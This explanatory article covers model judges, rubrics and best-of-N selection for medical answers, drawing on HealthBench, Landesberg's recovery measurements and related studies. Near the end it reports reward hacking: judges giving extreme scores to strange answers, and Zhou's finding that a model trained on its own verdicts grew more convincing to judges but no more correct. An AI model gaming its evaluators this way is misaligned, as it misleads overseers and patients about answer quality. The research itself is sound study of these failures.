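# Choosing Among AI Answers with a Rubric: Model Judges, Self-Preference and Clinical Accuracy

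## The parts: generator, candidates, judge and rubric

A large language model will usually give different answers if asked the same question several times. In some systems, the model writes several answers, a judging model (often the same one) scores each against a written list of criteria, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of answers. It could be useful in medicine: if a model answers a question about chest pain well four times out of five, selection could keep the fifth answer from reaching the user, provided the judge can reliably tell it from the good ones.

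The model that writes the answers is the *generator*, and each answer is a *candidate*. The *judge* is the model that scores or compares candidates using a *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually weighted. Each *criterion* describes one thing an answer may do, such as naming a warning sign, and an answer either meets it or does not. Negative criteria describe mistakes, so an answer loses points for meeting one.

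*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a paper on judges for open-ended tasks, describes a typical version of the procedure. The generator writes N complete responses to a question. The judge scores each response separately, using the question and the full rubric, and returns a whole number from 0 to 100, where 50 means that the response partly satisfies the rubric. A program then selects the response with the highest score, breaking ties in favor of the one generated first. Because the judge's scores can't be used to tell whether it chose well, a separate grader assesses the test answers one criterion at a time.

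### Why one model gives different answers

*Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), explains that language models work by estimating how likely a sequence of words is, given the text so far. The model builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. One early draw can therefore change the rest of the answer. For example, a reply that opens with "Call an ambulance" will continue differently from one that opens with "This is usually harmless".

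A setting known as the temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draws are. If the model gives token *i* the raw score z_i, the chance of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose three tokens have chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent at T = 1. At T = 0.7, the same raw scores give about 69, 26 and 5 percent. As T approaches zero, the model picks the top token nearly every time, so the candidates become copies of one another and there are no differences to select on.

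Even at a temperature well above zero, the candidates may not differ much. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted pairs of similar answers, so they called GPT-3.5 twice at a temperature of 0.7. Some of the pairs were so alike that people could not tell the answers apart.

### Why the choice needs a judge

For some tasks, an ordinary program can choose the best answer by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against tests. Neither method works for free-text medical advice. Zheng and colleagues considered it extremely hard to write a rule-based program to judge answers to open-ended questions, and they found older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE ineffective too. Those measures score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, largely by counting shared words,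 so "Do take a double dose" can score well against "Do not take a double dose" because only one word differs.

Physicians can tell these sentences apart, but their time is scarce. Genovese and colleagues describe a project in which three clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital records, or about seven minutes per statement. In another project, a model judge took 22 seconds to evaluate a clinical summary that took a physician about ten minutes. A panel of physicians is also not an option when a patient is waiting on a screen for a reply. A model can judge instead, but the reviewers worry that a model that can write a flawed recommendation can also approve one.

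### Three ways to judge the same sentence

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, forgot yesterday's tablet. One candidate contains the sentence "Take two tablets tonight to catch up." This is bad advice because a double dose raises the risk of bleeding.

In *direct scoring*, the judge sees only that answer and gives it a number, perhaps 15 out of 100. It might instead give 60 if the rest of the answer is clear and sympathetic, and a reader couldn't tell from the number alone what went wrong.

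In *pairwise comparison*, the judge compares the answer with another one, such as "Take your usual dose tonight and tell your clinic", and picks the better of the two, in this case the second. This ranks the two answers but doesn't establish whether either is good enough to send.

In *criterion-by-criterion rubric scoring*, the judge checks the answer against separate statements and marks each one as met or not met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one such statement from HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI: "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". If an answer makes this recommendation, the judge marks the statement as met and a program subtracts 8 points.

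The formats differ in how many calls to the judge they require. With eight candidates, direct scoring takes eight calls. Comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues warn that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. A rubric of eleven criteria takes 88 calls if the judge checks one criterion at a time.

They also fail in different ways. Direct scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that yes-or-no criteria avoid problems with calibrating a scale and with the order of the answers. But much then depends on the person who wrote the criteria. If nobody had thought of double doses, the candidate might not have lost any points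 for the dangerous sentence.

Real systems often mix the formats, so the label "rubric-based" doesn't fully specify how a system judges answers. The 0-to-100 judge described above reads a whole rubric but returns a single number. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics, calls this implicit aggregation and notes that it hides what each criterion contributed. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which uses rubrics to train a medical model, has its judge compare two answers on each listed criterion and then name an overall winner. It accepts the result only if the same answer wins when their order is swapped. In all these arrangements, the rubric is the standard and the judge is whatever applies it, a distinction the survey draws clearly.

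### What the scores are for

Developers use judge scores to rank models, train them, and choose an answer for a user. They can use the same judge and rubric for all three, but how much damage a given mistake does depends on the use.

On a benchmark, each model's score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions. If the judge scores one answer too high and the next too low, much of the error cancels out and the ranking of the models may still be correct, but a consistent bias towards one model remains in the average.

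Training uses the score as a reward and adjusts the generator to increase it. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites Gunjal and colleagues, who turned weighted rubric criteria into rewards and reported a substantial relative improvement on HealthBench over rewards from a simple rating scale. However, the generator can also learn whatever the judge rewards by mistake. *The Rules of the Game* lists this exploitation of rubrics as an open problem in the field.

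Choosing an answer at the moment of use leaves the generator unchanged and depends only on how the judge ranks a few candidates for one question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) states that this helps only if the candidates differ in quality and the judge can detect the difference. A judge that gives every answer to an easy question 90 and every answer to a hard question 50 can look accurate across a whole dataset, even though its choice among the answers to each question is random. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, reports that many deployed systems select answers this way. It also found that judges were less accurate at picking a verified answer from a group than at telling it from one alternative. Evidence from benchmarks and training therefore applies only partly to selection, which determines the answer a patient or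 clinician reads.

### From chat answers to medical rubrics

Model judging became common with the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They cite their own earlier blog post and several parallel efforts, but found no systematic study of the method. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other.

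That result concerns which reply people prefer, and preference is a weaker thing than correctness. On ten mathematics questions, judged in both orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 cases. In some instances it could solve the problem when asked separately, and the wrong answer in front of it led it astray. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. (The paper also raised the suspicion that judges favour their own answers, but had too little data to settle it.)

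Few medical questions have a single reference solution. When many answers would be acceptable, a rubric can serve a similar purpose by giving the judge something outside the answer to check it against. The idea comes from education, where teachers have long used scoring guides to make their standards explicit. Developers of language-model benchmarks began using rubrics on a large scale in the mid-2020s, and HealthBench is the best-known example in medicine. By June 2026, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) listed a Chinese legal benchmark with 12,337 expert-written criteria, a financial one with 15,656, and a set of real patient questions from a cancer helpline.

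### HealthBench

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending where a model must reply, and 48,562 unique criteria for scoring the replies. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. HealthBench covers 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

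The physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark, describes HealthBench's conversations as largely model-generated, with some prompts from people trying to make models fail and others that grew out of search queries. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, including emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and global health. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following.

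A typical conversation has eleven criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, a reply earns 7 points for meeting the criterion "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". In the 3,474 English-language rubrics that Agnoli and colleagues used, about 30% of the criteria were negative. Physicians wrote most criteria to fit a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had validated, recur across many. The judge, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion without its points, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. A program then adds up the points and divides by the maximum possible for that conversation.

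To test the judge, Arora and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of physicians, using 29,511 replies and 60,896 physician grades, roughly two per reply. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians confirm with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge finds. The score for "not met" is computed the same way. Averaging the two prevents a judge from scoring well by always giving the more common verdict. If physicians mark 90% of cases as met, a judge that always returns "met" is right 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.47.

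Arora and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 randomly chosen replies and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for agreement among physicians. The judge therefore agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, partly because physicians often disagree.

The check also covers less of the benchmark than its size suggests, because the physicians graded replies only on the 34 consensus criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts each criterion every time it appears in the full benchmark, and finds 8,053 consensus entries and 49,184 written for particular questions. The test didn't compare the judge with physicians on this second type, which makes up about 86% of the entries. The judge may well perform equally well on them, but we can't conclude that from the 0.709.

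The criteria themselves also contain errors. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation reviewed by clinicians, traced several contradictions to merging rubrics from different physicians. In a case about postpartum depression, a −9 criterion on caffeine conflicted with a +5 criterion in the same rubric. A reviewer resolved the conflict by limiting the penalty to amounts "beyond an appropriate range". Other criteria were too incomplete for any judge to apply.

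HealthBench came with a subset called Hard, on which leading models scored 32% at the time. HealthBench's main successor is HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models. The cases cover consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

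Both benchmarks were still in use in the second half of 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) listed them among the tests the company uses to track its models. In November, *InclusionMed* (2026) included HealthBench Professional in a wider set of medical tests, with a correction for answer length. OpenAI had meanwhile added a benchmark for mental health conversations, built with more than 80 licensed experts and presented in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

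Physicians' answers do not score especially well on such rubrics. On HealthBench Professional, doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. In *ClinConsensus*, where every case has 30 equally weighted criteria, hospital physicians' answers met about ten on average. The physicians probably left out things that other physicians had put on the list, rather than getting two thirds of their medicine wrong. Rubric scores reward coverage as well as accuracy, so a judge that picks the highest-scoring candidate may be picking the most complete answer rather than the most correct one.

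## Picking one answer from many

Best-of-N selection returns the candidate with the highest score, i* = argmax_i S_i, where S_i is the judge's score for candidate i. If several candidates tie for the top score, the program returns the earliest or picks one of them at random. Only the order of the scores matters. A judge that gives every answer twenty points too many still picks the same winner, although the inflated scores would let too many answers past a fixed pass mark. Rescaling the scores can't fix a bad judge's choice, because any correction that preserves their order also preserves the winner.

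### Counting answers instead

Majority voting does without a judge. The program extracts the final answer from each candidate, counts how often each one occurs, and returns the most frequent. This works when correct reasoning tends to arrive at the same answer while mistakes scatter. Weighted voting brings the judge back in. The program adds up the scores behind each distinct answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

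a* = argmax_a Σ S_i, summed over the candidates i whose final answer is a.

Suppose a question asks for the dose of a drug given at 15 mg per kilogram to a child who weighs 20 kg. The correct answer is 300 mg. Three of the five candidate answers are 300 mg, with scores of 60, 55 and 50. The other two are 450 mg, with scores of 90 and 40. Best-of-five picks 450 mg because one of those two has the highest score. Majority voting picks 300 mg by three votes to two, and weighted voting picks it by 165 points to 130. Weighted voting would have picked 450 mg if the judge had given the three correct candidates only 30 points each.

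In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared these rules on three mathematics tests and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Their generator was a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Their judge was a much smaller model that they trained on mathematics solutions to output a single number. The table gives the percentage of questions each rule got right, with 32 candidates per question for every rule except the first.

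| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

Choosing the highest-scored of 32 answers (best-of-32) beat generating a single answer on every test, but on the mathematics tests it did worse than choosing the most common answer. One wrong answer with an inflated score can decide a best-of-N choice, but in a vote it has to outweigh all the answers that agree with one another. Weighted voting beat both methods on all four tests.

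Using a judge can also give worse results than using none. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a small test on 30 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. With four candidates per question, the judge's top-scoring candidate was right 3 times, the first candidate 4 times and the majority answer 6 times. Letting the same judge decide only in cases that passed a separate evidence check raised the number of correct answers to 8. The judge did worse than the first candidate by only one question, so this is weak evidence that judging hurts. But the majority answer's better result shows why any test of a judge should include majority voting where voting is possible.

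Voting is possible only when the program can tell whether two candidates give the same final answer, as it can with a number, a multiple-choice letter or a short name. Two paragraphs of advice about chest pain will almost never match word for word, and a model that sorted them into "same advice" and "different advice" would itself be a kind of judge. Best-of-N doesn't require matching answers, so it is the usual rule for free text.

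### The ceiling

A judge or vote can pick a right answer only if one is among the candidates, so its accuracy can't exceed the chance that at least one candidate is right. If each of N candidates is right with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2, it is 59% for four candidates and 83% for eight.

Real ceilings are often lower than the formula predicts, because p varies from question to question. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had a very small model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. About 3% of its answers were right. If every problem had been equally hard, 62% should have had at least one right answer among the 32, but only 41% did. The model presumably solved some problems occasionally and others almost never, and extra candidates add very little for problems it almost never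 solves.

To get an answer better than the best candidate, a system has to change what the generator writes. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by judging each reasoning step as the model produces it. The program proposes a next step and accepts it with a probability that depends on two scores: one for whether the step is correct, and one for whether the solution so far is likely to lead to the right answer. If it rejects the step, it tries again, up to five times. A majority vote then picks among the finished solutions. On average this was more accurate than sampling complete solutions and voting afterwards, but the final vote still requires answers that a program can count.

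The distance between blind choice and the ceiling gives a natural scale for a judge. *Recovery* is the share of that distance that the judge covers:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_perfect − Q_random),

where Q is the average true quality of the answers that each method returns. A judge no better than chance has a recovery of 0%, one that always finds the best candidate has 100%, and a harmful judge has a negative value. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, perfect selection would have solved about 37% of the 120 problems that they held back for testing. Averaging the scores of five judges solved 10%. Against a baseline of roughly 3%, that is a recovery of about a fifth.

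### Correlation across prompts and within them

Eddie Landesberg measured recovery on a much larger scale in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate replies: two from Llama-3.3-70B under the same instructions, one from the same model under different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100. Landesberg treated the dataset's reference label for each reply, a number between 0 and 1, as the reply's true quality.

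GPT-5 picked the best of four replies for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Recovery was only 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%), even though GPT-5's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 across all the replies, a level that teams often take as a sign that a judge is safe to use.

The correlation of 0.47 mixes two kinds of agreement. Each score splits into two parts,

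S_{x,i} = μ_x + ε_{x,i},

where μ_x is the average score for prompt x and ε_{x,i} is the amount by which candidate i lies above or below that average. The labels split in the same way. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. GPT-5 was fairly good at telling the prompts that drew good replies from those that drew poor ones. That lifts the overall correlation, but μ_x cancels when the program compares candidates for the same prompt.

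Within-prompt correlation excludes μ_x. It is the correlation between scores and labels after subtracting each prompt's mean score and mean label. For GPT-5, it was 0.27.

The remaining differences in the scores were also small. When one reply's label was ten points higher than another's on a 100-point scale, GPT-5's score was on average less than two points higher. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, which would be roughly five points apart if evenly spaced, so many real differences in quality were too small to raise a reply to the next score.

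### Why ties turn selection into chance

When GPT-5 scored pairs of replies to the same prompt, it gave both replies the same score in 66.5% of pairs, although the labels tied in only 16.1%. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two replies shared the top score for 99% of prompts.

Landesberg works through a small example. Four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection returns the first. If the judge gives all four the same score, the program picks one at random, and the expected quality is

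(0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4 = 0.7425,

or about 0.74. The user would have done just as well with no judge, so recovery is zero. A judge that tied only the best two would do somewhat better: the expected quality would be 0.80 and recovery about 37%. Returning the earliest of the tied candidates doesn't help, since the order in which the generator wrote them says nothing about their quality.

Without ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, ρ, under a simple normal model. Let O be a candidate's quality and Z the judge's noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the judge's score be S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²)·Z. A candidate with score S then has an expected quality of ρS. The winner's expected quality is therefore ρ times the expected highest score, while perfect selection would achieve the expected maximum itself, so recovery equals ρ. GPT-5's correlation of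 0.27 should have given 27% recovery. Actual recovery was six points lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and other ways in which real scores depart from the model.

Landesberg also estimates that selecting among four candidates requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 for 50% recovery and 0.76 for 75%. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the estimated threshold for 25% recovery is 0.17, but GPT-5 recovered less than 25% with a correlation of 0.27.

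A finer scale would probably not solve the problem. With the judge's noise held fixed, replacing continuous scores with a 20-step scale lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The main problem seems to be that GPT-5 put most replies on the same few steps. Scoring each reply five times and averaging cut the share of prompts with a tied top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which suggests that many of the ties broke almost at random. Repeating the scoring only when scores were close gave nearly the same accuracy, 51.0%, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

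### Asking for a direct comparison

Pairwise comparison might reveal differences that the scores are too coarse to show. Landesberg tried it with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The gain came largely from pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally. The labels favoured one reply in 3,662 of these pairs. When GPT-5 compared those replies directly, it nearly always named a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

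The 61.2% is not an estimate for best-of-N, though, because choosing between two candidates is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs set an ordinary reply against a deliberately unhelpful one. Results with four candidates are mixed. On 3,741 prompts, ranking candidates by the comparisons they had won gave a recovery of 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for scores, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

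When Landesberg ran all six comparisons, they did worse than scores. GPT-4.1-mini, tested on 100 prompts, recovered 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores. GPT-5, tested on 40 prompts, recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5 scored replies one at a time in both this small test and the main one, but recovered 79.8% here and 21.0% there. Recovery evidently depends heavily on the prompts, candidates and labels, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another.

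### Other judges, other candidates

Five other judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts for Landesberg.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation was higher than within-prompt correlation for every judge. The judges differed widely, though, and the best one recovered more than two thirds of the possible gain. They date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may well do better. The labels, which Landesberg describes as a stand-in for true quality, also limit what we can conclude from the table.

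The choice of candidates matters as much as the choice of judge. Each prompt in the main dataset had a fifth reply that a model had written badly on purpose. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the ordinary replies apart. On 512 mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, recovery was only 30%, even though most of the variation in correctness was between candidates for the same problem. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score replies, recovery was 86.7%.

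A system that samples one model repeatedly faces a harder task than any of these, because its candidates are likely to resemble one another. Landesberg tested this in a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers per prompt from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.29. The judge picked the best answer for 27.4% of the prompts, and recovery was 2.2%. This is the only one of Landesberg's tests that matches how most best-of-N systems work, and the judge's choices brought almost no benefit. With so few prompts, though, the true recovery could be a good deal higher.

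*Time to REFLECT* also tests selection, but with candidates whose flaws are known in advance. A model altered the work of AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports, by inserting one specific error at a time, such as an invented finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim. Two annotators checked each altered version. In the selection test, the judge scored the original alongside four to seven flawed versions and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score than all of them.

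Judges struggled even with a single flawed version. The best result was 45.7% for errors in the agent's reasoning, 54.5% for errors in its use of tools and 47.5% for errors in the final report. A tie counts as a failure, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. One judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 0% on reasoning errors. Scores fell further from pairs to groups, and the drop was largest when the judge had to read the agent's full record of searches and reasoning. Some drop is inevitable, since the unflawed version has to beat each added candidate.

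GPT-5.4 judged more accurately when it scored smaller pieces of an answer. Its accuracy on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it scored individual steps, and its accuracy on report errors rose from 38.0% to 55.3% when it scored sections of the report. These figures come from pairwise comparisons with artificial errors, so they don't measure how much a real best-of-N system would gain. They do suggest that a single score for a long answer can hide a local mistake, such as one wrong dose in an otherwise sound page of medical advice.

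### When more candidates make things worse

A larger N raises the expected quality of the best candidate, but the program may not pick that candidate. Each score is the candidate's quality plus the judge's error, and the program picks the highest score, so the winner will tend to have an error in its favour. That error is likely to be larger when there are more candidates.

Afrin and Shihab put a bound on the effect. If the judge's errors on candidates for the same prompt have variance v and no unusually heavy tails, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

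b + √(2v · ln N)

on average, where b is the judge's general leniency on that prompt. With b = 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points, the bound is about 8 points for four candidates and 13 for 32. Leniency inflates the winning score without affecting who wins. The second term can change the winner, and it grows slowly but without limit.

An inflated score doesn't by itself mean a worse answer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) works out what happens to accuracy when the judge only passes or fails each candidate. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, α the chance that the judge passes a wrong one, and β the chance that it fails a right one. The judge then passes a share q = (1 − p)α + p(1 − β) of all candidates. If at least one candidate passes, the program returns one that did, and the answer is right with probability

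p(1 − β) / q,

which is the judge's precision. If none passes, the program has to return a failed candidate. The chance of that is (1 − q)^N, so accuracy approaches the judge's precision as N grows and goes no higher.

Extra candidates help little once the judge's precision limits accuracy. A judge that passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones has a precision of 87% if 60% of the candidates are right, and selecting from four candidates already returns a right answer 86% of the time. If only 5% of the candidates are right, the judge's precision is 19%. With 32 candidates, there is then an 81% chance that at least one is right, but selection still returns a right answer only 19% of the time, because wrong answers that pass outnumber right ones that pass by about four to one.

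In this model, accuracy levels off but never falls. It would fall only if the answers with the very highest scores were worse than those with merely high scores. That can happen when a judge is reliable on ordinary answers but gives extremely high scores to some strange ones. A strange answer rarely appears in a small sample but nearly always does in a large one. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

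Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured it with up to 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B. A reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, chose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as the number of candidates grew.

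To fix this, Yu and colleagues penalised unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions are poor for answers unlike those it trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from each score. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. This method requires access to the judge's internal representations, which users of a commercial model don't have. A simpler precaution is to measure true quality at several values of N and increase N only until quality stops rising.

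How hard one can safely optimise against a judge's scores depends on how well the judge knows the task. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that true quality first rises with the square root of the optimisation effort, then stalls or declines. Effort here means how far the selected answers have moved from the generator's usual output, and in best-of-N it grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Aouad and colleagues also account for the amount of training data. If the judge learned from M comparisons and the effort is K, the possible gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes log M, more search brings no further gain and risks harm. The formula closely fitted their tests on judges trained on up to 300,000 comparisons.

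Most of these results concern reward models. A general-purpose model that judges from a prompt has no comparable M, so the formula can't be used to choose N for it. Such judges can still fail in a similar way. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K. Zhou had it answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed near 20%. The wrong answers had become more convincing to other models too. Judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers even when all the judges had to agree.

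Training puts more pressure on a judge than choosing among a few candidates does, but Zhou reports the same pattern on code and competition mathematics with best-of-N and no training. The share of answers a judge accepts can exceed the share that are right by at most the generator's error rate, so an accurate generator limits the problem. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and Zhou found no such gap, even after training.

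## Writing a rubric and turning it into a score

A rubric breaks one large judgement into many small ones, and a program then has to combine them. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give the usual formula:

score = Σ w_k · v_k / Σ max(w_k, 0).

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and v_k is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The top of the fraction is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, including negative ones. The bottom is the sum of only the positive weights, which is the most any answer could earn.

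Suppose a 58-year-old writes that their chest has felt tight for half an hour and asks if it could be something they ate. The rubric has four criteria, and the generator has produced three replies.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +5 | met | met | met |
| Names other warning signs of a heart attack, such as pain in the arm or jaw | +3 | met | met | not met |
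| Tells the user not to drive to hospital | +2 | not met | met | not met |
| Suggests that the cause is probably harmless | −4 | not met | met | not met |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.5** |

The positive weights add up to 10. Reply A earns 5 + 3 = 8 points. Reply B contains all the right advice but also attributes the pain to indigestion, so it earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 6. Reply C only tells the user to call an ambulance and earns 5. The program returns reply A.

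Dividing by 10 doesn't change which reply is chosen, because all three replies share the same rubric. The division matters when someone averages scores over many questions whose rubrics differ in length. Scores can also fall below zero. A reply that only blamed indigestion would get −0.4.

### One wrong verdict

If the judge overlooks the reassurance in reply B, that reply scores 1.0 and wins. The user then gets the one reply that might persuade them to stay at home, even though 11 of the judge's 12 verdicts were correct. Of the 12 possible single mistakes, four make reply B win and a fifth makes A and C tie. If the judge gets each verdict right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the program returns reply A only about two-thirds of the time.

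Ninety percent may be generous. Tkachenko and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with experts on 367 criteria from professional tasks such as finance and physics, and the two agreed on 72.5%. (People without the relevant expertise agreed with the experts on 64%.)

A judge can misread a negative criterion by taking "met" to mean "did well", when a good answer should get "not met". The judging instructions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* explain this with examples, such as a concise reply that does not meet the criterion "Is overly verbose". A judge that made this mistake would deduct points from replies A and C for avoiding the false reassurance, and none from reply B, which gave it.

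The weights can also change which reply wins, even if the judge makes no mistakes. If the author had made the penalty −1, reply B would have won with 0.9. Under the original weights, reply B still beats reply C, although many physicians would probably prefer C's bare instruction to call an ambulance over the same instruction mixed with talk of indigestion. In a weighted sum, points for extra information can offset the penalty for a dangerous sentence. If the author wants a mistake to disqualify an answer, the penalty for that mistake has to be large enough to cancel all the points the answer could earn.

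Few authors seem to have a firm basis for their weights. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical, major and minor criteria weights of 5, 3 and 1. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) counts every criterion as one point for or against.

The score also depends on the judge, so it means little unless the reader knows which model gave it. When Tkachenko and colleagues had three models judge the same saved answers against HealthBench's rubrics, the average score was 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 with GPT-5 mini and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. All three judges ranked the two generators in the same order, so they differed mostly in strictness.

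### Three ways to put a criterion to the judge

The same rubric can produce different scores depending on how the program questions the judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested three settings. The judge can reply true or false, or rate from 0 to 10 how fully an answer meets the criterion. It can write a short critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. And it can see one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. By default, the judge saw one criterion per call and wrote a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict. Each experiment changed one of these settings.

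The main experiments trained two small generators, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. For each question the generator wrote eight answers, and the judge's scores served as rewards. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained generators on four test sets, including HealthBench. Two generators, two judges and four test sets give 16 comparisons for each choice.

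The paper also measured the judges' accuracy on fixed answers in eight settings. Three stronger models supplied the reference labels, with no physicians involved. Their true-or-false verdicts were combined by majority vote, and their ratings were averaged. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with other models, one of which, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the final generators.

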